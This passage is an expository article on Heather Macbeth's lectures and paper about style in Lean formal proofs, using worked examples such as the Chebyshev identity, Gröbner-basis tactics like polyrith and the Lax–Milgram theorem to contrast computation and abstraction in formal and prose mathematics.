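# Heather Macbeth's talks on machine-assisted proof

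## Macbeth, Lean and the 2023 workshop

Heather Macbeth is a geometer at Imperial College London who also writes mathematics as code that can be checked by a computer program called Lean. Macbeth is a maintainer of Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users build and share. On 17 February 2023, at a workshop in Los Angeles, Macbeth gave a lecture on what makes some computer-checked proofs attractive, and argued, roughly, that good style in such proofs leaves room for more computation and more abstraction than good style on paper. In April 2025, Macbeth looked for this style in proofs written by AI systems and found little of it (Macbeth, 2025).

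### What a proof assistant does

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave routine steps to the reader. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one in which every step is checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that in practice a computer does it. A *proof assistant* is a program for this task in which both definitions and proofs are code, and *formalisation* is the work of putting mathematics into that code. Proof assistants include Isabelle, Mizar, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular with mathematicians.

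A complete Lean proof can fit on one line. This one simplifies an example from de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), a set of lecture slides:

```
theorem tiny : 37 < 38 := by decide
```

The word `theorem` opens the entry, and `tiny` is a name that later proofs can use to refer to it. The statement, that 37 is less than 38, is between the colon and `:=`, and everything after `:=` is the proof. The word `by` means that tactics will follow. A *tactic* is a small program that constructs part of a proof when the author calls it. The tactic here, `decide`, works on statements that a mechanical procedure can settle with a yes or a no. It runs the procedure on 37 and 38, gets a yes, and packages the result as a proof in Lean's basic logical language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof against the statement, regardless of which tactic produced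 it. If the statement were 39 < 38, `decide` would fail and Lean would report an error.

This separation lets users rely on elaborate automation. A tactic may be long and full of bugs, but if it builds a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it. De Moura's slides illustrate this with a deliberate mistake. He defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, then tries to prove that 3 is odd using k = 2. Although 3 is odd, Lean rejects the proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. It accepts the proof with k = 1.

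Another proof in the slides, that the square of an odd number is odd, shows more clearly what the person still has to do. If n = 2k + 1, then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1, which is 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The person writing the Lean proof supplies the number 2k² + 2k, which is the only idea in the proof, and calls a tactic to finish the algebra. One such tactic, `linarith`, combines inequalities. In the example from Quanta Magazine's *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future* (2020), it takes the facts that a = 2 and b > a and confirms that 3a + 4b > 12. One of the two subjects of Macbeth's lecture is how much of a proof an author should leave to such programs.

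Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof is correct, so mathematicians still have to judge which theorems are interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, a correct theorem that interests no one.

### Mathlib

A proof in Lean can cite existing results from the Mathlib library instead of proving them again. Hales gives the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as an example. Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student, and Johannes Hölzl started the library in 2017 from parts of Lean's core library. In early October 2020, according to Quanta Magazine, it held 18,416 definitions and 38,315 theorems. It covered most of the first two years of an undergraduate degree, but almost nothing from complex analysis or differential equations. In October 2026 Hales gave its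 size as nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial portion of graduate school and some research topics.

Mathlib's contributors want one library whose parts all fit together. Earlier, Coq users had mostly defined the objects their own projects needed, each in their own way, and the libraries became jumbled. A definition in Mathlib also has to serve future users. When Sébastien Gouëzel wrote the definition of a smooth manifold, a general notion that includes curves and spheres, he had fifteen applications in mind that it had to be able to express, but he also had to keep it from becoming too general to work with. The definition came to 1,600 lines. Contributors make such choices routinely, so a preference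 for general definitions is part of their daily work.

### Macbeth's work

Macbeth's research is in Kähler geometry, which studies a class of curved spaces with complex coordinates, and in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study geometry. Macbeth's interest in proof assistants came later. Macbeth first tried one, Coq, in 2019, and told Quanta Magazine about a "crazy weekend" of working on it twelve hours a day.

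According to Macbeth's staff page, *Heather Macbeth*, Macbeth has written some 16,000 lines for Mathlib and substantially rewritten several thousand more. They range from boilerplate to graduate-level analysis and differential geometry, and include the manifold structure on the sphere, smooth vector bundles and Fourier series. Macbeth formalised a body of functional analysis with Frédéric Dupuis and Robert Lewis. Macbeth and Floris van Doorn formalised the Gagliardo–Nirenberg–Sobolev inequality, which bounds the size of a function by the size of its derivatives. Macbeth also reviews other people's contributions as a maintainer and sits on the project's admin team.

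Macbeth also has a textbook in draft, *The Mechanics of Proof*, an introduction to proof that Macbeth calls "bilingual" between English and Lean. It grew out of a discrete mathematics course at Fordham University in New York, where Macbeth then worked. Many of the course's exercises were in Lean, and Macbeth first taught that version in spring 2023, the same season as the Los Angeles lecture.

Macbeth's most widely repeated remark comes from the 2020 Quanta article, where Macbeth explained why anyone would spend evenings typing known mathematics into a computer. Macbeth was "investing time now" so that someone later could enjoy the result. De Moura still had the remark on a slide in May 2026. In the same article, Macbeth predicted that it would likely be decades before Lean was a research tool. It took about six years. In early 2026, Taylor and a colleague, Jaume de Dios Pont, had two of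 their joint papers in Lean within a month, and more than a dozen others in their field have since done the same. AI systems wrote the code. Decades was a sensible guess in 2020, when people were still entering the mathematics by hand.

### The workshop in Los Angeles

The lecture was part of Machine Assisted Proofs, a workshop that the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) at the University of California, Los Angeles, held from 13 to 17 February 2023. According to IPAM's *Machine Assisted Proofs*, the aim was to bring mathematicians and computer scientists together to discuss what proof assistants, automated reasoning, computer algebra and machine learning might do for pure mathematics. The organisers wanted equal numbers from the two communities. Terence Tao, who called himself the lead organiser, posted short notes on the talks during the week, which give a fair idea of how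 widely the speakers' interests varied.

Adam Topaz opened with the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had challenged the formalisers to check a theorem of his because he still had some doubts about its proof, and a team led by Johan Commelin did so in Lean. Topaz discussed the project's unexpected benefits beyond verification. According to de Moura's later slides, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. De Moura's own talk surveyed Lean 4. Tao noted the prospect it raised of massive collaborations in which nobody needs to review or trust any single contribution, because Lean verifies them all.

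The abstract for Patrick Massot's talk on 15 February, *Formal mathematics for mathematicians and mathematics students* (2023), focused on what formal methods could do for the exposition of mathematics rather than on verification. The talk included a demonstration of software that turns a Lean proof into an interactive web page for human readers. The next day, in *Deep learning in interactive theorem proving* (2023), Jason Rute of IBM surveyed attempts to have neural networks find formal proofs. Tao noted that some of these attempts were inspired by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go.

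De Moura's prospect and Massot's are in some tension. If Lean verifies every contribution, nobody has to read the contributions in order to trust them, whereas Massot wanted formal proofs to give people something better to read. Macbeth, who spoke on the last day, was closer to Massot, but his software produced a new text for the reader, while she asked what good writing would be in the formal text itself.

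Macbeth (2023), in *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics*, starts from an oddity: people who formalise a proof often end up using more general concepts and also more calculation, though the two might seem opposed. In ordinary mathematical writing, a sudden algorithm or a sudden move to generality jars on the reader, and Macbeth calls these "tonal shifts". Macbeth argues that both are acceptable in a formal proof because the text has instant cross-references to its prerequisites throughout. Macbeth planned to finish with sketches of some proofs that are attractive by this standard.

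The lecture survives as a video recording and that one-paragraph abstract. Macbeth gave a fuller account in a paper with the same title, *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics*, posted on 7 May 2024, nearly fifteen months after the lecture, and then published in the proceedings of ICMS 2024, a conference on mathematical software. The paper compares prose and formal writing through five case studies. Like the abstract, it finds that good style differs between the two in computation and abstraction, and concludes that formal mathematics has its own aesthetic. The 2023 abstract names no examples, so without the recording, the case studies are evidence only of what Macbeth argued in 2024, not of what the audience saw in Los Angeles.

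### Other talks and meetings

Macbeth has spent a lot of time getting other mathematicians to use Lean. The dates below come from Macbeth's staff page and the Lean community's *Lean-related conferences and events*.

| Date | Meeting | Macbeth's part |
|---|---|---|
| 11–15 July 2022 | Lean for the Curious Mathematician, ICERM, Providence | Co-organiser |
| 2022 | Microsoft Research Summit | Speaker |
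| 13–17 February 2023 | Machine Assisted Proofs, IPAM, Los Angeles | Speaker (17 February) |
| 21–26 May 2023 | Formalization of Cohomology Theories, Banff | Co-organiser |
| 5–16 June 2023 | Graduate summer school on formalisation, Berkeley | Co-organiser |
| June 2023 | AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning, US National Academies | Planning committee |
| 2023 | National Academies webinar on the same theme | Speaker |
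| 27–31 May 2024 | Workshop for women and mathematicians of minority gender, Edinburgh | Co-organiser |
| 24–27 April 2025 | Autoformalization for the Working Mathematician, ICERM, Providence | Speaker (27 April) |
| 9–13 June 2025 | Big Proof, Isaac Newton Institute, Cambridge | Co-organiser |
| 16–27 June 2025 | Lean workshop, Simons Foundation, New York | Co-leader and lecturer |

Macbeth was interested in computation before the IPAM lecture. In 2022 she wrote notes for a tutorial at ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, on making Lean work with Sage, a computer algebra system. She also had early contact with AI researchers. Koretsky (2023) records in *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* that the planning committee for the National Academies workshop included Tao and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Macbeth was one of the four reviewers of the proceedings.

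Macbeth's teaching is best documented for the Simons Foundation workshop, which she led with Kontorovich and Antoine Chambert-Loir for 57 graduate students, postdocs and other early-career researchers. According to the Lean community's *Simons Foundation Lean Workshop*, Macbeth lectured twice on geometry in the first week and three times in the second on metaprogramming, which in Lean includes writing new tactics. Macbeth and four others then wrote a tactic called `maximize`, which takes an expression and finds the upper bound that follows from the facts already available. For example, from x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 4, it should find that x + y is at most 7. The user can then click to replace the call with a line that states the bound and proves it by `linarith`, which leaves a plain inequality that is easy to read.

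In May 2026, Bhavik Mehta presented joint work with Macbeth and Carneiro at an ICERM workshop on the formalisation of analysis. Stony Brook University's *Techniques and Tools for the Formalization of Analysis* lists among the organisers' aims developing abstractions and tools that would prevent duplicated effort. The talk, *Formally verifying numerics for differential equations* (2026), described a project to check in Lean a method for proving that differential equations have solutions. A computer first finds an approximate solution. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges certain to contain the true values, then bounds the error. Finally, the Banach fixed-point theorem, a general result about maps that shrink distances, guarantees that an exact solution lies nearby.

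## Why a formal proof can leave more to computation

A single line of a Lean proof may call a tactic that carries out thousands of steps. Macbeth bases a standard of style on this in *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics*, where she calls a formal proof attractive if it has "a short and simple recipe", even if the recipe produces a long and messy proof.

Formalisers have always used some computation. Macbeth uses the phrase computation "in the small" for cases where a step that looks obvious to a person expands into a chain of logical deductions, which a tactic fills in. Computation "in the large" occurs when the published proof already relied on a program's output, as did the proofs of the four-colour theorem and Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. Macbeth's subject is computation "in the middle", where a person could do the calculation by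 hand and, in a paper proof, normally would out of inertia. Hales and his collaborators found many such calculations when they formalised the Kepler proof. They had originally turned to the computer only after doing as much as they could by hand, but they used it freely in the formal version, and many laborious lemmas became automatic or unnecessary.

### Three whole numbers

Macbeth's simplest case comes from the classification of wallpaper patterns, the 17 kinds of symmetry that a repeating pattern in the plane can have. Some patterns have no reflections and three kinds of rotation centre, about which the pattern can turn through 1/p, 1/q or 1/r of a full circle. The whole numbers p, q and r satisfy 1/p + 1/q + 1/r = 1, and we may order them so that 2 ≤ p ≤ q ≤ r. The task is to find every solution.

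Conway, Burgiel and Goodman-Strauss, in a textbook that Macbeth quotes, argue from averages. If all three fractions equal their mean of 1/3, then p = q = r = 3. Otherwise p must be 2, and the other two fractions average 1/4. If they are equal, the solution is (2, 4, 4). If not, q must be 3 and r must be 6.

The Lean proof, which Macbeth wrote with Anne Baanen, gives bounds instead. The largest of three fractions that add up to 1 is at least 1/3, so p is 2 or 3. Once p is fixed, 1/q is at least half of the remaining 1 − 1/p. It is less than 1/2, since otherwise p and q would both be 2 and leave nothing for 1/r. These bounds allow only a few values of q, and the equation then determines r.

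| p | Bounds on 1/q | q | 1/r | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 1/4, less than 1/2 | 3 | 1/6 | (2, 3, 6) |
| 2 | at least 1/4, less than 1/2 | 4 | 1/4 | (2, 4, 4) |
| 3 | at least 1/3, less than 1/2 | 3 | 1/3 | (3, 3, 3) |

The formal text contains the bounds and an instruction to try every case, and the computer does the work in the table. The textbook proof is just as short, but its reader has to work out why "otherwise" p must be 2, whereas the bounds in the formal text give the reason.

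### Colouring 33 directions

The two styles differ more on the Kochen–Specker theorem, a result from quantum mechanics. The theorem is that the nonzero vectors in three-dimensional space cannot all be coloured red or green so that exactly one of every three mutually perpendicular vectors is green. The original proof used 117 directions. *Two simple proofs of the Kochen-Specker theorem* (Peres, 1991) uses only 33.

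Peres's argument uses two rules: any vector perpendicular to a green vector is red, and any vector perpendicular to two perpendicular red vectors is green. One of the three coordinate axes must be green, and by symmetry he can suppose it is the z-axis. The vectors (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) are perpendicular to each other and to the y-axis, which is now red, so exactly one of them is green. Reversing the x-axis swaps the two, so he can suppose that (1, 0, 1) is green. He makes two more choices in this way, by reversing the y-axis and by exchanging x with y. Each time, the symmetry must preserve the colours he has already fixed. The rules then determine the colour of one vector after another until two perpendicular vectors are both green, which is impossible. Symmetry reduces the number of starting positions he has to consider from 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 to one.

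John Harrison formalised the theorem in 2005 in another proof assistant, HOL Light, without using the symmetry. His program picks an uncoloured vector, tries it as red and as green, and in each case applies the rules as far as they go. If a branch has not reached a contradiction, the program picks another vector and repeats the process. Every branch eventually ends in a contradiction.

Harrison defended the plain search as easier to program. Macbeth thinks it is also the better proof to read. On this view, Peres's symmetries are an elaborate way to speed up a search so that a person can follow it on paper, and a computer doesn't need them. Harrison's text also omits the sequence of deductions in each branch, and Macbeth sees no particular insight in that sequence when someone writes it out.

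That seems right about the deductions. I am less sure about the symmetry. It saves time, but it is also a fact about the 33 vectors, and anyone who wanted to know where the set came from, or to look for a smaller one, would probably start with the symmetry.

### A polynomial identity

The third case needs algebra rather than search. The Chebyshev polynomials are a sequence that begins with 1 and x. Writing T(n) for the polynomial numbered n, each later one comes from the recurrence T(n+2) = 2x·T(n+1) − T(n), so that T(2) = 2x² − 1 and T(3) = 4x³ − 3x. The theorem is that for all natural numbers m and k,

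2T(m)·T(m+k) = T(2m+k) + T(k).

For m = k = 1, both sides are 4x³ − 2x. If x = cos θ, then T(n) = cos nθ, and the identity becomes the school formula for the product of two cosines. Mathlib's contributors had a reason to want a proof that used only algebra. The identity let them replace a trigonometric proof of another result, and the Chebyshev file no longer had to import the trigonometry library, according to mathlib's *multiplication of Chebyshev polynomials*, the note on the change that added the identity.

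The algebraic proof is by induction on m. The cases m = 0 and m = 1 follow from the definition. For the general step, we assume the identity for m and for m + 1, with every value of k, and prove it for m + 2:

2T(m+2)·T(m+k+2) = T(2m+k+4) + T(k).

On paper, the usual proof is a chain of equalities that starts from the left side, applies the recurrence and the assumptions wherever they fit, and arrives at the right side. Paul Halmos, in a well-known 1970 essay on mathematical writing, called such chains lazy, because they report the result of each act and leave the reader to guess how the author got it. He wanted a recipe for action instead. Macbeth's formal proof supplies one by listing the facts it uses. Each polynomial in this table equals zero:

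| Name | Polynomial | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | 2T(m+1)·T(m+k+2) − T(2m+k+3) − T(k+1) | the identity for m + 1, with k + 1 for k |
| g2 | 2T(m)·T(m+k+2) − T(2m+k+2) − T(k+2) | the identity for m, with k + 2 for k |
| r1 | T(m+2) − 2x·T(m+1) + T(m) | the recurrence at n = m |
| r2 | T(2m+k+4) − 2x·T(2m+k+3) + T(2m+k+2) | the recurrence at n = 2m + k + 2 |
| r3 | T(k+2) − 2x·T(k+1) + T(k) | the recurrence at n = k |

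The left side of the goal minus its right side is a combination of these five:

2T(m+2)·T(m+k+2) − T(2m+k+4) − T(k) = 2T(m+k+2)·r1 + 2x·g1 − g2 − r2 − r3.

We can check this by expanding the right side one term at a time. The product 2T(m+k+2)·r1 is 2T(m+2)·T(m+k+2) − 4x·T(m+1)·T(m+k+2) + 2T(m)·T(m+k+2). Adding 2x·g1 cancels the middle term and adds −2x·T(2m+k+3) − 2x·T(k+1). Subtracting g2 cancels 2T(m)·T(m+k+2) and adds T(2m+k+2) + T(k+2). Subtracting r2 turns −2x·T(2m+k+3) + T(2m+k+2) into −T(2m+k+4), and subtracting r3 turns −2x·T(k+1) + T(k+2) into −T(k). The result is the left side. Since all five polynomials are zero, so is the left side, and the goal follows.

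The expansion is routine. The only real decision is to use the assumptions with k + 1 and k + 2, and Macbeth explains in a footnote how to find those values. Suppose we use k + b in the assumption for m + 1 and k + c in the assumption for m. The resulting indices fall into four groups: m + {2, 1, 0}, k + {0, b, c}, m + k + {2, b+1, c} and 2m + k + {4, b+2, c}. The recurrence links only three consecutive indices, so each group must be three consecutive numbers or one number repeated. Therefore c = 2 and b = 1.

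### How a computer finds the multipliers

Nobody has to guess the multipliers 2T(m+k+2), 2x, −1, −1 and −1. The *ideal* generated by some given polynomials is the collection of all sums of their multiples, and *ideal membership* is the question of whether another polynomial belongs to it. Any polynomial in the ideal is zero wherever the given polynomials are all zero.

With one variable and one given polynomial, long division shows whether the goal lies in the ideal. Division can get stuck when there are several variables, even if the goal is in the ideal. Suppose we know that xy − 1 = 0 and y² − 1 = 0, and want to prove that x − y = 0. Neither xy nor y² divides x, so division cannot begin. But y(xy − 1) − x(y² − 1) = x − y, so x − y is in the ideal.

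Bruno Buchberger's algorithm deals with this by enlarging the list. It takes two polynomials, multiplies each so that their leading terms match, and subtracts. Here that produces x − y. The algorithm then divides the result by the polynomials already on the list and adds any nonzero remainder to the list. It stops when no pair produces anything new. The final list is a *Gröbner basis*. It generates the same ideal, and dividing a polynomial by it leaves no remainder exactly when the polynomial is in the ideal. If the program also records how it made each new entry, it can recover multipliers for the original polynomials.

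In the Chebyshev case, the program treats x and the ten different T's as 11 unrelated variables. For a paper proof, an author would have to name these variables, type the five polynomials and the goal into the program, and persuade the reader that they were copied correctly. That is more trouble than doing the algebra by hand. In Lean, the statements are already in electronic form.

Lean does not have to trust the algorithm either. A tactic called `linear_combination` takes the multipliers and checks them, and Macbeth (2024), in *Narrowing the scope of `linear_combination`*, explains how. The tactic forms the proposed combination of the known equations, subtracts it from the goal, and uses a lemma that reduces the goal to showing that the difference is zero. Ordinary algebraic simplification does the rest. With the facts above in place, and the indices written in a uniform way, the last line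 of the Chebyshev proof could be:

```
linear_combination 2 * T (m + k + 2) * r1 + 2 * x * g1 - g2 - r2 - r3
```

This method cannot prove some true goals. For real numbers, x² = 0 implies x = 0, but x is not a multiple of x², so no multipliers exist and the author needs a further argument.

### Polyrith and its replacements

Dhruv Bhatia, an undergraduate at Brown University, contributed `polyrith`, the tactic that found multipliers for Lean users, in July 2022. Lewis announced it in *polyrith* (2022) on 12 July, the morning after it entered Mathlib. Macbeth lectured on *Algebra Tactics* at ICERM the same day. Her accompanying tutorial, *Algebraic computations in Lean* (2022), was aimed at mildly painful calculations, the kind that fill a couple of paragraphs on paper.

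The tutorial's opening chapter, *Basics of polyrith*, first asks for a proof that a = 9, given complex numbers a and b with a − 5b = 4 and b + 2 = 3. Written as a chain of equalities, the Lean proof takes five lines. With `linear_combination` it takes one, `linear_combination h₁ + 5 * h₂`, which adds five times the second equation to the first. Readers do a page of such exercises by hand and then learn that they could have typed `polyrith` every time. That tactic collected the known equations and sent them over the internet to Sage, which ran a Gröbner basis computation and returned the multipliers. `polyrith` then checked them in Lean with `linear_combination` and displayed a "Try this" link that, when clicked, replaced the word `polyrith` with the finished line. Lewis wanted users always to make this replacement, so that no proof in the library would depend on an internet connection.

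The user still had to supply the right facts. In *Using polyrith*, Macbeth sets the Chebyshev identity as an exercise and gives a broken proof that applies the assumption to m + 37 and k × 37, deliberately useless values that the reader has to replace with ones that work. Another exercise is about quaternions, four-part numbers that can describe rotations. Showing that a certain 3 × 3 matrix is a rotation requires checking nine polynomial equations, and the Lean proof calls `polyrith` nine times.

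Problem size was also a limit. On the day of the announcement, Bolton Bailey tried Pascal's hexagon theorem, with 24 variables and 12 known equations, and Sage timed out. Bailey later suspected that his version of the theorem was missing a condition and might be false.

`polyrith` no longer works because the Sage server it relied on has shut down, according to Mathlib's documentation. Irving (2025) asked about alternatives that December in *Is there a substitute for polyrith yet?*, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London replied that requests, possibly from AI models, had somehow overwhelmed the server. He added that old proofs were safe, because every successful call had produced a `linear_combination` line that needs no server.

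The nearest successor to `polyrith` is `grobner`, which arrived with Lean 4.24 in September 2025. Morrison (2025), in *cutsat and grobner macro frontends to grind #29468*, proposed testing it with the old `polyrith` tests. *Formalizing Gröbner Basis Theory in Lean* (2026) describes it as a thin wrapper around `grind`, a general tactic that combines several kinds of automated reasoning. It runs entirely inside Lean. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Algebraic Solver (Commutative Rings, Fields)*, the solver turns equations into rewriting rules, so xy + x − 2 = 0 becomes a rule for replacing xy with 2 − x. One of the reference's examples proves that if three numbers add up to 3, their squares to 5 and their cubes to 7, then their fourth powers add up to 9.

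`grind` failed when Irving tried to use it to prove that x² − 2x + 1 is never negative, although the expression is just (x − 1)². Lean's *Init.Grind.Tactics* warns against using it where the number of cases grows explosively, as in large colouring problems, so a bigger version of Harrison's search would still need its own program.

`grobner` does not report its multipliers. *A Macaulay2-Lean interface for proofs in Lean*, by Ballard, Leykin and colleagues, describes a tool they are building to get the multipliers from Macaulay2, another algebra system. They do not yet have an example where their tool succeeds and `grind` fails. In one example, Macaulay2 found the multipliers in a few seconds, but the largest had 16,024 terms, and Lean could not check the resulting equation. Macbeth's "mid-sized" computations are far smaller, with five multipliers that fit on a line.

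### The details a reader skips

In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), Macbeth extended the argument to research in general. Even in proof-based mathematics, she said, "there's still a lot in there that is actually computation". Tactics can take over that part, so authors can concentrate on explaining ideas.

Others in the article had doubts. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal said that his own understanding comes "from getting your hands dirty" and not from the bigger picture. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto could imagine understanding a new result as a whole without knowing all its details, but he dislikes that feeling and would have to learn to accept it.

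The wallpaper case should not trouble Granville, since any reader can fill in the table in a minute. The Chebyshev case partly supports him. Macbeth found k + 1 and k + 2 by lining up indices by hand, and the automation was no help until then. She also expects readers to see at a glance that the algorithm can handle a goal, and people probably learn to see that by doing a fair amount of algebra themselves. An expert loses little by skipping the expansion, but a student might lose more. The best explanation of the identity is still the cosine formula, and automated algebra would not have led a reader to it.

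Litt's complaint is easier to meet if he can recover the details when he wants them. A proof written with help from `polyrith` includes the multipliers, so he could expand them as above. A proof that calls `grobner` gives him only the list of facts and Lean's confirmation that they suffice. The `grobner` proof is closer to Macbeth's ideal of a short recipe but further from what Litt wants.

In all three cases, though, the reader knows what kind of work the computer did, either trying every possibility or looking for multipliers. Granville and Litt were talking about AI systems that may soon prove whole lemmas, some with proofs that are pages long. A reader who skips one of these proofs cannot tell whether it contains only routine work or the one new idea in the paper.

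## Why a formal proof can use more abstraction

Many arguments prove more than their authors needed. For example, a proof written for one kind of space may work unchanged for a much larger class. In a 1950 essay, Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, urged writers to find the ideas that separate theories share and put them "in their proper light". By contrast, Halmos, whose attack on chains of equalities helped Macbeth's case for computation, advised authors that they can often let readers notice for themselves that a proof is more general than its theorem.

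Macbeth gives two reasons why prose writers tend to side with Halmos. The main one is psychological, since readers find unfamiliar general concepts hard to take in. The other is practical, since a reader who has never met a concept must look it up and then trust that it applies to the case at hand, so it is more courteous to write out the special case. In Lean the psychological reason remains, but the practical one almost disappears. The name of a concept leads straight to its definition and to the theorems about it, and Lean will not apply a theorem until the author has proved all of its conditions.

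### The Lax–Milgram theorem

Macbeth's main example in *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics* is a theorem that guarantees solutions to certain differential equations. *Elliptic boundary value problems*, a chapter of Cambridge lecture notes, begins with the problem of finding the electric potential in a region surrounded by a perfect conductor, given the charge in that region. Some calculus turns this into the problem of finding u such that B[u, v] = f(v) for every v. The vectors u and v belong to a real Hilbert space H, which is a complete vector space with an inner product ⟨u, v⟩ and lengths ‖u‖. *Complete* means that any sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. B turns two vectors into a number and is linear in each, and f is a continuous linear map from H to the real numbers.

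The theorem is that exactly one such u exists if there are positive constants α and β such that, for all u and v,

- |B[u, v]| ≤ α‖u‖‖v‖, and
- B[u, u] ≥ β‖u‖².

The proof first constructs a continuous linear map A from H to itself such that B[u, v] = ⟨A(u), v⟩. It is then enough to show that A takes every value in H exactly once. By the second condition and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

β‖u‖² ≤ B[u, u] = ⟨A(u), u⟩ ≤ ‖A(u)‖‖u‖.

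Dividing by ‖u‖ gives β‖u‖ ≤ ‖A(u)‖, which also holds when u = 0.

The next step is the one that Macbeth compares in prose and in Lean. It shows that A is injective (different inputs have different outputs) and that its range is closed (any limit of outputs is an output). The prose proof is direct. If A(u₁) = A(u₂), the inequality applied to u₁ − u₂ gives β‖u₁ − u₂‖ ≤ 0, so u₁ = u₂. Now suppose that the outputs A(u₁), A(u₂), A(u₃), … converge to w. The inequality gives

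‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖ ≤ (1/β)‖A(uᵢ) − A(uⱼ)‖,

so the inputs get arbitrarily close to one another as the outputs do. Since H is complete, the inputs converge to some u, and since A is continuous, A(u) = w. To finish the theorem, suppose that w is perpendicular to the whole range. Then β‖w‖² ≤ ⟨A(w), w⟩ = 0, so w = 0. A closed range with nothing perpendicular to it except 0 must be all of H.

The step about injectivity and closed range hardly uses the Hilbert space. All it needs is distances. A map f between two metric spaces, which are sets with a notion of distance d, is *antilipschitz* if for some constant K

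d(x, y) ≤ K·d(f(x), f(y)) for all x and y.

A is antilipschitz with constant K = 1/β. Mathlib's *Antilipschitz functions* contains general lemmas that every antilipschitz map between metric spaces is injective, and that its range is closed if the map is also uniformly continuous and its domain is complete. In the Lean proof, which Daniel Roca González contributed in 2022, the whole step is one line: A is uniformly continuous and antilipschitz, so it is injective and has closed range.

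The comparison is fair because Mathlib's *The Lax-Milgram Theorem* follows the lecture notes by Peter Howard from which Macbeth took the prose proof. But a prose proof can be just as brief as a formal one. The Cambridge notes state that A is "bounded below, hence is injective and has closed image", and then repeat the direct argument in brackets. Their author knew the general fact and had a name for it, but didn't assume that the students knew it, which is the courtesy Macbeth describes.

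### One lemma, several theorems

Yury Kudryashov introduced the antilipschitz lemmas in 2020 for a different theorem. A *contraction* is a map f from a space to itself that multiplies all distances by at most a single constant k < 1. By the contraction mapping theorem, also called the Banach fixed-point theorem, every contraction f of a complete space has exactly one fixed point, a point x with f(x) = x.

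The connection is easiest to see in a Hilbert space. Let g(x) = x − f(x), so that the fixed points of f are the zeros of g. Then

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ (1 − k)‖x − y‖,

and g is antilipschitz with K = 1/(1 − k). It is therefore injective and has at most one zero. To find the zero, start anywhere and apply f again and again. Each move is at most k times as long as the one before, so the values of g along the way tend to 0. The range of g is closed, so 0 is in it. (The full theorem also covers spaces where points cannot be subtracted, so its proof has to work with the distances themselves.)

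In a journal article, repeating half a page of argument does little harm. Macbeth compares a formal library to an encyclopaedia. The library's contributors build everything up from the axioms, so they will probably need both theorems eventually, and sharing the argument saves work. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, give another reason to share arguments. A prose author can appeal to "the proof of" an earlier lemma when that proof shows more than the lemma states. Lean users cannot, because once Lean has checked a proof, later work can use only the statement. Anyone who wants part of the argument has to copy it or turn it into a separate lemma.

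Generality also spreads more easily through a formal library. Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the formal turn*, quotes Riccardo Brasca, a Mathlib contributor, as saying that after he removed an assumption from a theorem, an automatic check could flag every later theorem that no longer needed it. Nobody could do that by hand for all the papers that cite a fifty-year-old result.

But people have to find the shared lemma before they can use it. Macbeth admits in a footnote that her argument from repetition requires one to be "something of a Platonist", as she is, and to believe that an argument has a natural setting, clear enough that the next person will formulate it in the same way and so find the existing version. The antilipschitz lemmas are a test of this belief. In February 2025, in the thread *Antilipschitz for linear maps* on the Lean community's chat server, Kudryashov (2025) pointed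 out that three Mathlib lemmas about derivatives made essentially the same assumption in three ways. One used the word antilipschitz, one wrote out the inequality, and the third assumed that the map was invertible, which was more than it needed. He also wanted to extend such lemmas to spaces with no distance, for which "antilipschitz" is too narrow. He proposed four common forms, others suggested more, and the thread ended within a week without a decision.

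The contributors recognised a single idea behind the three versions, as Macbeth would expect, but they had not converged on one formulation, and the duplication went unnoticed until the original theory's author spotted it. So part of the saving comes from maintenance. New abstractions also have a drawback for anyone looking for a proof. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) notes that they make proofs shorter but increase the number of possible next steps. And some repetition has no general theorem behind it. Commelin and Topaz give the example of "connectivity reduction", in which one proves a result about graphs or similar objects by reducing it to connected ones. The details vary so much that "only the proof strategy generalizes".

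### Semilinear maps

Macbeth's earlier work with Dupuis and Lewis provides a second example. The map A in the Lax–Milgram proof comes from the Fréchet–Riesz theorem, which says that every continuous linear map from a Hilbert space to its scalars takes the inner product with some vector v. Over the real numbers, the correspondence between v and the map is linear. Over the complex numbers, multiplying v by c multiplies the map by the conjugate of c, which is a − bi if c = a + bi. Textbooks tend to prove results for linear maps and then extend them to maps of this second kind "by analogy". Lean has no proof step for this, and Mathlib had two separate constructions of the correspondence, one real and one complex.

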